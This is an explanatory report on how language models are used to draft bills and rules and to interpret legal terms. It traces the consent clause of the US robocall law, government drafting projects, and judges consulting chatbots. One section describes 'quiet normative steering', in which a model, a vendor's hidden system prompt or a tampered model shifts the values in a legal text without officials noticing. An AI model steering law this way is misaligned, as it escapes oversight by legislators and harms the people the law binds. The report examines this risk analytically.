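# Language models in drafting and interpreting law, and how they could shift its values unnoticed

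## How does a policy choice become law, and where can a language model take part?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people who make and apply law have used them at work since about 2023. Legislators and their staff use them to draft bills, agencies use them to write and parse rules, and some judges ask them what a disputed word means. The best-known risk is a plain mistake, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. A less visible risk is that a model that supplies legal wording may settle a question of values that no official has considered, because the wording determines who carries a burden and who gets the benefit of a doubt.

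Scholars know relatively little about how legislatures draft bills, as Hart points out in the *Yale Law Journal*, and theories of how to read statutes mostly leave drafting out. The US law on automated telephone calls is a useful case because its public record is unusually clear on one small point of wording, whether a person's consent to such calls must be in writing. Different officials answered that question four times between 1991 and 2026.

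### One clause from 1991 to 2026

By 1991, more than 180,000 businesses were using machines that dial a number and play a recording, reaching over 7 million Americans a day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report No. 102–178* (1991). Over 40 states had passed laws against the practice, but a state has no power over calls from outside its borders. Senator Fritz Hollings called computerized calls "the scourge of modern civilization", as quoted in *Zavareei Statement Before Subcommittee on Constitution and Civil Justice* (2017).

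A policy can be as simple as stopping computers from calling people at home unless they have agreed to it. To turn it into a bill, legislative counsel, the career lawyers who write bill text for legislators, need details that the policy does not contain. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, lists some of them: whom the policy covers, who administers it, whether penalties are civil or criminal, and when it takes effect. Where the client has no answer, the drafter often has to propose one. The Queensland Government's *Drafting process*, a guide for Australian officials, notes that the drafter "is not a mere scribe". Under the same guide, drafters treat the instructing official's silence on any part of a draft as approval.

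The bill Hollings introduced on July 11, 1991, required any consent to be in writing. Telemarketers asked for exemptions for calls announcing that an order was ready, calls to collect debts, and recordings asking a customer to hold for an operator. The committee refused all three but, in response to the same concerns, dropped the writing requirement. It reasoned that many people order goods by telephone and may agree aloud to a computer calling back. Both chambers passed the bill that November. The clause in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, permits the calls with the "prior express consent of the called party" and does not specify the form of consent.

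In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes detailed rules under the act, changed the requirements for sales calls. Its final rule, *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2012), required prior express *written* consent for recorded telemarketing calls and left more flexibility for purely informational ones. The FCC explained in its order that one aim was consistency with a similar Federal Trade Commission rule.

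Radley Bradford, who had a service plan with a pest-control company in Texas, then sued the company over recorded calls to his cell phone. While his appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the act and must interpret it themselves, as the National Law Review reported in *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders* (2025). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Bradford in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX*, with an opinion by Chief Judge Elrod. The judges looked to the ordinary meaning of "express consent" when Congress passed the act and concluded that it covers both oral and written consent, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit holds written consent not required for telemarketing calls*. They did not strike down the FCC's rule, which still applied where courts had not rejected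 it, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* noted. A company with only a customer's spoken agreement could therefore place a recorded sales call in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi that the rule forbade in other states.

### Where a model fits

A model could have done part of the work at every stage of this history, and governments already use models for several of these tasks.

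| Stage | People responsible | Work a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy instruction | Legislator or minister | Summarise thousands of complaints; suggest remedies |
| Drafted clause | Legislative counsel | Write the clause; check definitions and cross-references |
| Amendment | Committee members and staff | Summarise what industry and consumer groups want; write replacement wording |
| Enactment | Members who vote | Summarise the bill for people who will not read all of it |
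| Agency rule | Agency officials | Draft the rule; sort public comments; compare it with other agencies' rules |
| Interpretation | Judges, lawyers, officials | Answer a question such as "Does express consent include oral consent?" |
| Judgment | Judge | Recommend an outcome; draft the opinion |

Drafting puts words directly into the law. The other tasks affect the law indirectly, but they can matter as much. Suppose a summary of the 1991 bill includes the requirement that callers have consent but omits that spoken consent is enough. The bill's text stays the same, but a member who cares about written proof and reads only the summary would not know to object.

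### The legal terms

A *drafting choice* is a point in a legal text where several wordings fit the policy instruction but give different people different rights, duties or burdens. One example is whether to put "written" before "consent". Another is whether to use "shall" or "may", since in federal bills "shall" makes an action compulsory and "may" leaves it optional.

Many US judges start from a text's *ordinary meaning*, what it would mean to ordinary speakers of the language. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a real case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. The paper also quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested at the hearing in *Duguid* that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. No court does this routinely, and judges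 rely on their own sense of the language, on dictionaries and sometimes on large collections of text. Their answers can be surprising. In August 2026, for example, another appeals court held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the part of the robocall law that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules (WilmerHale, *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls*, 2026).

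Lawmakers sometimes defer part of a decision on purpose by using an *open-textured term*, one whose application to some cases is left to later judgment, such as "a reasonable time" for callers to honour a request to stop. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Many legal words are both ambiguous and vague.

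*Rules* and *standards* differ in timing in the same way. A rule fixes the condition in advance (45 miles per hour), while a standard leaves it to later judgment (a reasonable speed). The 1991 bill contained a rule requiring a dialling machine to release the line within five seconds of notice that the person had hung up. If the bill had required the machine to release the line "promptly", a judge would have had to decide how many seconds that allows.

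A *legal default rule* applies when a legal text does not address a point. For example, a federal bill takes effect on the day of enactment unless it provides otherwise. The unrelated term *model default* refers to what a model writes or decides when its instructions leave a choice open. If an official asks for a clause requiring consent without specifying its form, and the model writes "written consent" nine times in ten, that is a model default. Legislatures and courts create legal default rules, which a lawyer can look up, whereas model defaults come from training and are usually found by running the model many times and counting the results.

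### How a model produces its text

Models work in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the first phase of training, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which mostly just continues text. Given the line "Must consent be in writing?", it may produce four more exam questions, because questions often come in lists in its training text. Developers then train it further on example requests paired with suitable responses, which makes it an *instruction-tuned model*.

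Most commercial models also go through *preference training*, in which raters compare different answers to the same request and the model is trained to give more answers of the kind they prefer. The raters may be people or other models applying a written set of principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that such principles rely on deliberately ambiguous words such as "biased" and "legitimate". This training is an obvious way for values to enter a model. Raters who reward caution in everyday conversation could make a model more likely to add safeguards to a statute, even though nobody had statutes in mind.

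A developer or vendor gives the model a set of standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, which the user usually does not see. A company selling a drafting tool to a parliament could use it to tell the model to prefer civil to criminal penalties. The parliament's staff would see only drafts with civil penalties.

The same prompt can give different answers because the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Say that after the words "prior express" a model gives "consent" 70 percent and "written" 30 percent. About three drafts in ten will then require writing, and each draft goes on from its own wording, so they drift further apart. A setting called temperature, T, controls the spread. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *zᵢ*, then

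pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the 70–30 split holds at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 makes it about 84–16, and as T approaches zero the model outputs "consent" every time. Even then, an online service's output can vary a little, since rounding in the arithmetic may depend on what else the server is processing. The vendor may also have changed the model or the system prompt since yesterday.

Researchers can sometimes read a model's probabilities directly instead of drawing an answer at random. Purushothama and colleagues end a yes-or-no question with the cue "Final answer is:" and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, adding up variants with different capitalization. They rightly do not treat a result such as 80 percent for "yes" as a measure of how confident the model is.

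### Quiet normative steering

*Quiet normative steering* happens when a model shifts the values in a legal text or ruling, and the people responsible for that text or ruling neither choose the shift nor notice it. The shift may be an accidental by-product of training, or it may be intended by a developer, a vendor, or an outsider who has tampered with the model.

Suppose Hollings's staff had been able to give a model only the instruction to ban recorded calls to people who have not agreed to them, and the model had written "prior express consent". That wording fits the instruction but omits the written proof of consent that Hollings's own bill required. If nobody on the staff thought about the form of consent, the protection would be lost before the bill reached a committee. Congress enacted the same words, but in 1991 telemarketers made a request, senators took a position on it, and the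 committee published its reason, so an opponent could find out whom to argue with and about what.

That history is *open advocacy*, and so is a lobbyist's signed draft. Open advocacy may shift the law a long way, but the people responsible know who wants what. A *plain error*, such as a wrong citation, is wrong whatever one thinks of telemarketing, and anyone with a law library can confirm it. A plain error can also shift the law's values. If the instruction had specified written consent and the model left it out, the omission would move a burden from callers to the people they call. A reviewer could still catch that by comparing the draft with the instruction, but the cases are harder when the draft passes that comparison.

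A case can still meet the definition when people know that a model helped. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes two early uses of ChatGPT. A Massachusetts senator's bill on AI carried a printed notice that ChatGPT had helped draft it. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, a councilman got a complete ordinance from a 49-word prompt and disclosed its origin only after the council had passed it. The Massachusetts notice was more honest, but it did not identify the points that the senator had left open and the model had filled.

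The word "shift" implies a starting point. If a sponsor has a known view, as Hollings did, that view is the starting point. If nobody has considered the question, the draft has to be compared with what the responsible people would have chosen if someone had set out the options, or with what the office would have written without a model. Neither is easy to establish, and a human draft is not a neutral baseline, because human drafters fill gaps too.

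The nearest published idea is what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "normative smuggling", in which a model settles an ambiguous term by its own criteria instead of the user's, and the result looks neutral. It is one of several harms they trace to *ambiguity collapse*, which happens when a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings without saying so. They mention an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. Quiet normative steering also includes fresh drafting, omissions and recommended outcomes, but only when the people responsible fail to notice the steering.

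People often settle the meaning of ambiguous words too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models separately: one model applies the same tendency across a vast number of requests, users often take its output as the final answer, and there is no identifiable author or procedure to appeal to. Their argument is conceptual and based on examples, and they do not measure how often the harm occurs. The third reason is weaker in a legislature or court, which has its own procedures, provided someone there sees the model's choice.

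Unlike most text that language models produce, legal text binds people who never saw the draft, and courts go on interpreting it for decades. In 2014, Facebook began sending automated login warnings to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account. He sued under a law that allows up to $1,500 per violation. His claim depended on a 1991 definition of dialling equipment, which must be able to "store or produce" numbers to dial, "using a random or sequential number generator". Facebook's system was covered if the final phrase applied only to "produce". The Supreme Court held in 2021 that it applied to both verbs, relying partly on the comma in front of it, and Duguid lost. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but doubted the grammatical rule behind it. He gave counterexamples such as "She likes to swim and run wearing track spikes", where the final phrase applies only to "run".

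The Court said that it must interpret what Congress wrote, and that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress. Judges who read statutes this way would presumably give the same weight to a comma written by a model. Rabanos and Spaić reach a compatible conclusion from legal philosophy, arguing that a text produced without any intention can still be law and that courts can interpret it. Theorists who think law requires an author's intention would disagree, but their view gives little practical help to someone whose case depends on the clause.

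Wording in one legal text can also shape others. The FCC wrote its 2012 rule to match another agency's, and when Congress inserts a new provision into an old statute, the old definitions apply to it unless someone changes them. So a definition that nobody examined in the first draft can determine the scope of provisions added thirty years later.

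## Where are governments drafting law with models, and how good are the drafts?

In 2023, Ted Lieu, a California congressman, introduced a resolution that he called the first piece of federal legislation written by an AI. ChatGPT had generated the text, which supported Congress's focus on AI, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* A resolution of this sort expresses an opinion and creates no rights or duties. The Porto Alegre ordinance of the same year is binding law, and the council passed it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. It is probably still the clearest case of a legislature enacting a text written entirely by a model.

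*From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, in which 88 percent of parliaments reported using AI. The figure covers any use, so it would include a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe its debates. It may also miss some use, because members and staff turn to tools their institution has not approved.

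Drafting law is a much smaller part of this activity. The table shows how far the best-documented projects had got by December 2026.

| Place | Task for the model | Furthest stage known |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Draft regulations | Plan, plus one unpublished draft rule |
| Republican Study Committee, US House | Draft budget provisions | Policy framework, January 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Propose amendments to laws | Plan, April 2025 |
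| US housing department | Recommend regulations for deletion | Presentation and instructions to staff |
| Virginia | Scan regulations for possible cuts | Governor's order to all state agencies |
| New Zealand | Write explanatory notes | Proof of concept |
| Italian Senate | Group similar amendments | In use |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Classify and analyse legislative material | In use and expanding |
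| Estonia | Check bills for errors | Prime minister's suggestion |

The published accounts of these projects contain no example of a law or final rule that a model wrote, but some may exist. A congressional staff member told Politico that people who use AI for drafting tend not to talk about it, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

### New legal text

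The US Department of Transportation has the most explicit plan. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from records and interviews with six staff members, that the department intended to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule.

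More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter told them that Gemini could handle 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords, and got a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency proposes and explains a rule. One staff member recalled that the text of the rule itself appeared to be missing. Another recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into a preamble, the part that explains the rule, "word salad".

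That view of preambles is risky for the department. A preamble contains the agency's reasons, and a court can strike a rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the reasoning is poor. The public also uses preambles to find out why an agency made a choice. In 2012, for example, the FCC explained that it wanted its consent rule to match another agency's. If a model writes the preamble after officials have chosen the rule, it may give reasons that none of them had.

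ProPublica also learned from a staff member that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. An internal AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated August 26, requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results that go into a final document. The department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days under the policy, but staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system.

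In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that is to use AI to track how laws work in practice and to propose amendments.

House Republicans built a tool for the narrower purpose of complying with the Senate's Byrd Rule. Budget bills that go through a procedure called reconciliation need only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes, but the rule requires each provision to affect the budget. In 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such rules, ruled against several measures in the Republicans' tax bill (Deseret News, 2026). The Republican Study Committee, the main conservative group in the House, then developed the tool to sift documents and generate text that complies with the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Its training drew on "thousands" of documents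 about the rule, as the Washington Examiner's *Republican leaders temper expectations of pulling off reconciliation 2.0* reported. The committee used it for a January 2026 plan of $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, a framework and not yet a bill.

Rewording a policy to pass a procedural test can change its substance. Suppose members want to stop hospitals from charging a certain fee. A ban might fail the Byrd Rule because it has no real effect on the budget, while a tax on hospitals that charge the fee might pass. But a rich hospital can pay the tax and keep charging the fee. A lawyer who suggested the switch would probably explain that to the member, whereas a tool set to find compliant wording might make the switch without comment.

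Many drafts in Congress come from ordinary chatbots. Four staff members who work on drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House, and outside groups also write bills with Claude and ChatGPT. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism over an amendment summary generated by Claude. She said she had not used AI for the amendment itself, and that "most staff use it". Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been voted on in either chamber. This leaves open how many bills contain a clause or a definition from a model, and even one of these would be enough to change who has a right or a duty.

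The US House has been introducing Microsoft's Copilot, and training began in February 2026. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, reported in written testimony that March that staff felt behind and were unsure what the House permitted.

Some politicians have begun to set limits. Kitson's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (2026) reported in November that Roberta Metsola, the parliament's president, told members that AI can help draft amendments but that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. A California lawmaker wants an amendment that would stop AI from writing the state's laws, arguing that AI "is not the 4th branch of government", according to WBAA's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

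### Cutting existing rules

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, to help cut regulation by a third. The software scans regulations and guidance for passages that agencies could streamline, and it can draft legal text with citations. McQue reported that the US Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group, DOGESC, also used Vulcan's tools, and that the company had not responded to requests for comment. Beneath the article, a commenter signing as Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, called the account "very inaccurate", denied that the company works with either organization and said that nobody had contacted it. The commenter did not specifically dispute the work in Virginia.

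In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the process from documents obtained by Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. The model reads each section of HUD's regulations and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Staff then review the recommendations in a spreadsheet. Their instructions describe the eliminations as "the default case", and staff who disagree must note the reason. According to the version of the instructions that HUD (2026) released, the model will work their explanations into the draft of the proposed rule.

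One stated aim was to remove burdens "beyond what Congress has legislated". The FCC's requirement of written consent for recorded sales calls would be a natural candidate for deletion, since the statute requires only "prior express consent". If it were marked for deletion, it would be removed unless an official found it among a thousand or more other sections and defended it in writing.

DOGE told HUD's staff about this default, so it isn't an example of steering values unnoticed. A less visible shift could happen a step earlier, when the model judges whether a statute requires a given section. Lawyers often disagree about such questions, and someone with hundreds of rows to check may accept the model's answer without opening the statute.

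One of FedScoop's sources said it was unclear whether HUD had written or repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations. *FAR from the APA* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) repeats a report that DOGE used SweetREX to write all the deregulatory measures at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If this second-hand account is right, that is a much larger use than any documented at HUD.

DOGE's estimates of the time saved also look unreliable. In its presentation, DOGE estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 public comments takes about 36 hours of human work, which SweetREX would cut to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. So the true saving could be larger than DOGE claimed, or the 36 hours may describe a much more superficial review than agencies carry out.

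### Work around the text

Most other governments have started with tasks that leave the legal wording to people. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a model on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this test and several projects elsewhere. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that its staff can compare them and spot attempts to delay a bill by filing large numbers of amendments. Italy's Chamber of Deputies backs a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that classifies and analyses legislative material, by adding an internal chatbot and easier access to outside models.

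Governments also use models to sort responses to public consultations. British officials used a tool called Consult to sort over 50,000 responses on water policy into themes. According to the government, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking it. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. A comment that supports a rule but asks for one exemption does not fit neatly into any of those groups, and officials who see only the totals will not learn of the requested exemption.

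The Estonian case is the best argument for using models to check legislation. A member of the public built an AI tool to look for mistakes in laws. It found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Professionals had missed this plain error, but once the tool flagged it, anyone could confirm it by reading the text. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider such tools.

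### The House's drafting lawyers

In the best-known complaint about quality, Politico reported that the House Office of the Legislative Counsel takes longer to repair an AI-drafted bill than to write a new one. The claim came from an anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology, though The Next Web in places presented it as the office's own finding. Warren Burke, the head of the office, wrote in testimony in March 2026 that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer produced it. He added that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", so he expected the main effect to come later. Neither Politico nor Burke gave a measurement, such as the hours spent on AI drafts compared with those on other drafts of similar length.

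Requests to the Legislative Counsel's office rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, compared with the same period two years earlier (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). News reports often link the rise to AI, but Burke did not. In his later testimony, which covers the first 13 months of each Congress, the increase was 5.7 percent.

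| Requests to the office | Congress from 2023 | Congress from 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| Remainder, by subtraction | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

If both counts measure the same thing, there were slightly fewer requests after the first 60 days than in the previous Congress. The steady spread of chatbots would not produce that pattern. One party had just won the presidency and both chambers, which may explain some of the early rush. The long-term growth also began before chatbots. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress of 2015–16 and 9,709 in that of 2021–22, nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released. Request counts would miss much of AI's effect anyway, because a request with a bad 40-page draft attached counts the same as one with a two-line idea.

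Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble telling whether money should take the form of a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". Suppose a bill is meant to help families with $1,000 of childcare costs. A deduction reduces taxable income, so it saves $370 for a family in the 37 percent tax bracket, $120 for a family in the 12 percent bracket, and nothing for a family that owes no income tax. A refundable credit of $1,000 is worth $1,000 to each of them. If the sponsor asked for a credit and the model wrote a deduction, the model made an error. If the sponsor asked only for "tax relief for childcare", both versions follow the instruction, and the model has made a drafting choice that favours one group of families over another.

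A second example was a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. The exclusion can be accidental or deliberate, and the text is the same either way. Wrong citations to existing law are easier to catch, because software can check them. The office already has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence.

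The office had 73 attorneys to catch the subtler problems in April 2025, up from 47 in 2018, but their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. To save time, Burke set up the office's first "formatting only" track, which formats clients' own text without any legal review. A staff member could use it for a finished chatbot draft, though Burke did not design it for that purpose.

### Tests of the models

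Researchers have tested models on tasks close to drafting, but hardly on drafting itself. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) used 15 Romanian legislative proposals on labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure, each with an official statement of reasons (*expunere de motive*). They gave six models a description of the legal changes in each proposal and asked each model to write the most likely statement of reasons. They repeated this five times for every model and proposal, producing 450 outputs. Another model then graded each output against the official statement, from 1 to 5, on overall closeness, coverage of the arguments, and agreement about facts such as dates and article numbers.

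| Model | Closeness | Arguments | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The scores are high, but the grader was lenient and didn't distinguish well between answers. It never gave less than 3, and it gave Llama 3.3 exactly 4 for arguments in 97 percent of cases. It also tended to give longer answers higher marks (a correlation of 0.56). The three leading models wrote at least about twice as much as the others, so some of their lead may be due to length. Lucau and Voicu report these problems themselves. Another problem is that their significance tests appear to treat the five runs on each proposal as independent evidence, although the study has only 15 proposals.

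Proposals that implemented European Union directives or amended procedures scored 4.53 on average, while one that set aside money for a particular religious institution scored 3.93. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the models do well when the reasons follow a familiar template but invent plausible-sounding reasons for politically unusual bills. Claude Haiku had the widest gap between its scores for arguments and facts, which the researchers interpret as the right kinds of argument with wrong details, including fabricated article numbers. A busy reader could easily assume from the competent structure that the details are right.

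The official statement is an imperfect standard, since a government may not publish its real reasons for giving money to a church, but a model's wrong guess about the published reasons still matters for law. When the US Senate committee dropped the writing requirement from the robocall bill, its recorded reason was that customers who order by telephone may agree aloud. A model asked to explain the change might have offered a different reason, such as the cost of paperwork for small firms. If that explanation had gone into the record, a court consulting it later would have read a purpose that no senator had.

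Lucau and Voicu also argue that this ignorance of context is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable political lean. Their evidence better supports the claim that ignorance of context is a risk than the claim that a political lean matters less, because they scored closeness to the official reasons and did not measure which political direction the departures took.

A test at George Mason University came closer to real legislative work. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick asked ChatGPT and Grok to analyse the provisions of the FoRGED Act, suggest improvements, compare it with earlier reforms and predict legal challenges. The bill, from Senator Roger Wicker, would overhaul how the US Defense Department buys equipment. According to *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, a panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee found the summaries and comparisons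 helpful. The panel thought the models were less persuasive than human drafters and weaker on what interest groups wanted. It also noted that the models could not always explain the gaps in their knowledge. The panel's verdict is best read as informed opinion, because the university's account gives no scores and the panel knew it was reviewing AI output.

There seems to be no public benchmark for drafting statutes or regulations, and no blind comparison in which experienced drafters grade bill text without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The closest tests are of court papers.

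The drafting part of *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, has models write complaints and statements of defence, which another model scores against a list of criteria. The developers chose a grader that agreed best with human experts on the other two tasks, but a different grader agreed better on drafting. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared consumer complaints written by models with those written by human experts. Claude 3 and the humans did better than the other models, and evaluators often praised the human drafts for strategic framing and attention to detail.

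Skill at drafting complaints is weak evidence of skill at drafting statutes, because a complaint only has to cover one client and past events, while a statute has to work for people and situations its drafter will never see. The models in all these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes with citations and dates. But better models would not remove the problem with the childcare bill, because the choice between a credit and a deduction depends on what the sponsor wants.

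### The case for using models, and the objections

The usual argument for drafting with models is speed, but the time saved depends on how long checking takes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies not use a model's output where verifying it takes as much effort as doing the work. An agency lawyer can easily check whether a model has read one court decision correctly, but checking a claim that a rule is consistent with *all* relevant decisions means redoing most of the research. If the anonymous adviser is right about the House office, many AI-drafted bills fail this test. The British consultation probably passes it, if 22 hours of checks were enough to find responses in the wrong group.

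Legislators without staff have a stronger case for using models. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, told McQue that legislators there have neither offices nor paid staff. She used models to study how other states protect the data they hold and found a California law that way. She contacted a digital-rights group about the law and introduced a bill based on it. The model influenced her choice of template, but she knew its source and consulted other people. Without a model, a legislator in her position may end up with a lobbyist's draft or no bill. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly said that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them.

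Calo worries that because models learn from existing laws, their drafts may repeat old approaches when legislators want a new one. The George Mason panel raised the same concern. Human drafters also copy existing statutes, often with good reason, because courts have already settled what the words mean. Unlike a model, though, a human drafter who copies a clause can usually name the statute it came from.

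Another objection is that drafting is part of deciding. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling, quoted by Ascher, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A legislative lawyer writing a penalty clause will notice if nobody has chosen between civil and criminal penalties, and can ask. A model will normally write a complete clause, which hides the missing decision. The objection is weaker when someone uses the model to list open questions before drafting starts. Ascher's advice to ask for competing views and uncertainties would support this use.

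Defenders of AI drafting reply that many people read a bill before it becomes law. Calo points out that senior staff and members vet first drafts. Priestley is less sure that text arriving late is reviewed as carefully. Lobbyists could write an amendment with a model and hand it to a committee chair, and it could pass without a lawyer reviewing it, though she knew of no case of this happening.

Federal agencies face a further risk, because they must show a court that they reasoned properly. The law forbids them to rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider, and Goodwin and Salem argue that an agency cannot rule out such reliance when it uses a commercial model whose training it knows little about. Agencies usually buy such software on ordinary commercial terms, which give them little power to demand training details. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate for that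 information, but even a full description of the training data would not explain why a model produced a particular phrase. Ascher suggests a more practical approach, in which officials who review a draft see the prompts that produced it and run the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. At the Department of Transportation, they would have to look at the prompts within a week, unless someone had saved them as official records.

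## Can a model tell a court what ordinary people take a legal text to mean?

Courts do not have the time or money to poll 100 ordinary speakers about the meaning of each disputed word, the method Chief Justice Roberts imagined. A chatbot answers in seconds, and judges in three American appeals have described trying one in their published opinions. The chatbots' answers did not decide any of the three cases, so the opinions show how the method works but little about its influence.

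### Landscaping, restraint and a dog in a hot car

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden border. After a lawsuit alleged that a child had been injured on the border, Snell wanted his insurer to defend him. His policy used the word "landscaping" without defining it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described spending hours on that word. One dictionary tied landscaping to plants and another to appearance, but Newsom had once regraded his own yard for purely practical reasons and considered that landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline gave him a gut feeling that it was not landscaping, but he could not explain the feeling and did not trust it.

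His clerk then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer covered any change to the visible features of land, including paths, fences and water features, for aesthetic or practical purposes. They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered that it would be under a broad definition but not under a narrow one limited to vegetation.

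The court did not have to choose, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. He lost for that reason, although ChatGPT's answer would have helped him.

Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter, without touching him. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" anyone. In *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024), the court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions had extended the phrase to any situation where a victim has no choice but to comply. Judge Rosenbaum, who wrote the opinion, had to follow those decisions but thought them wrong. She worked from dictionary definitions of "physically" and "restrain" and concluded that the restraint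 must act on the body.

Newsom agreed with Rosenbaum. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", ten times each. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but he found that they shared a core meaning, that restraint requires bodily contact or an object such as handcuffs. The answers made no difference here either, because precedent fixed the result and dictionaries had already led Rosenbaum to the same reading.

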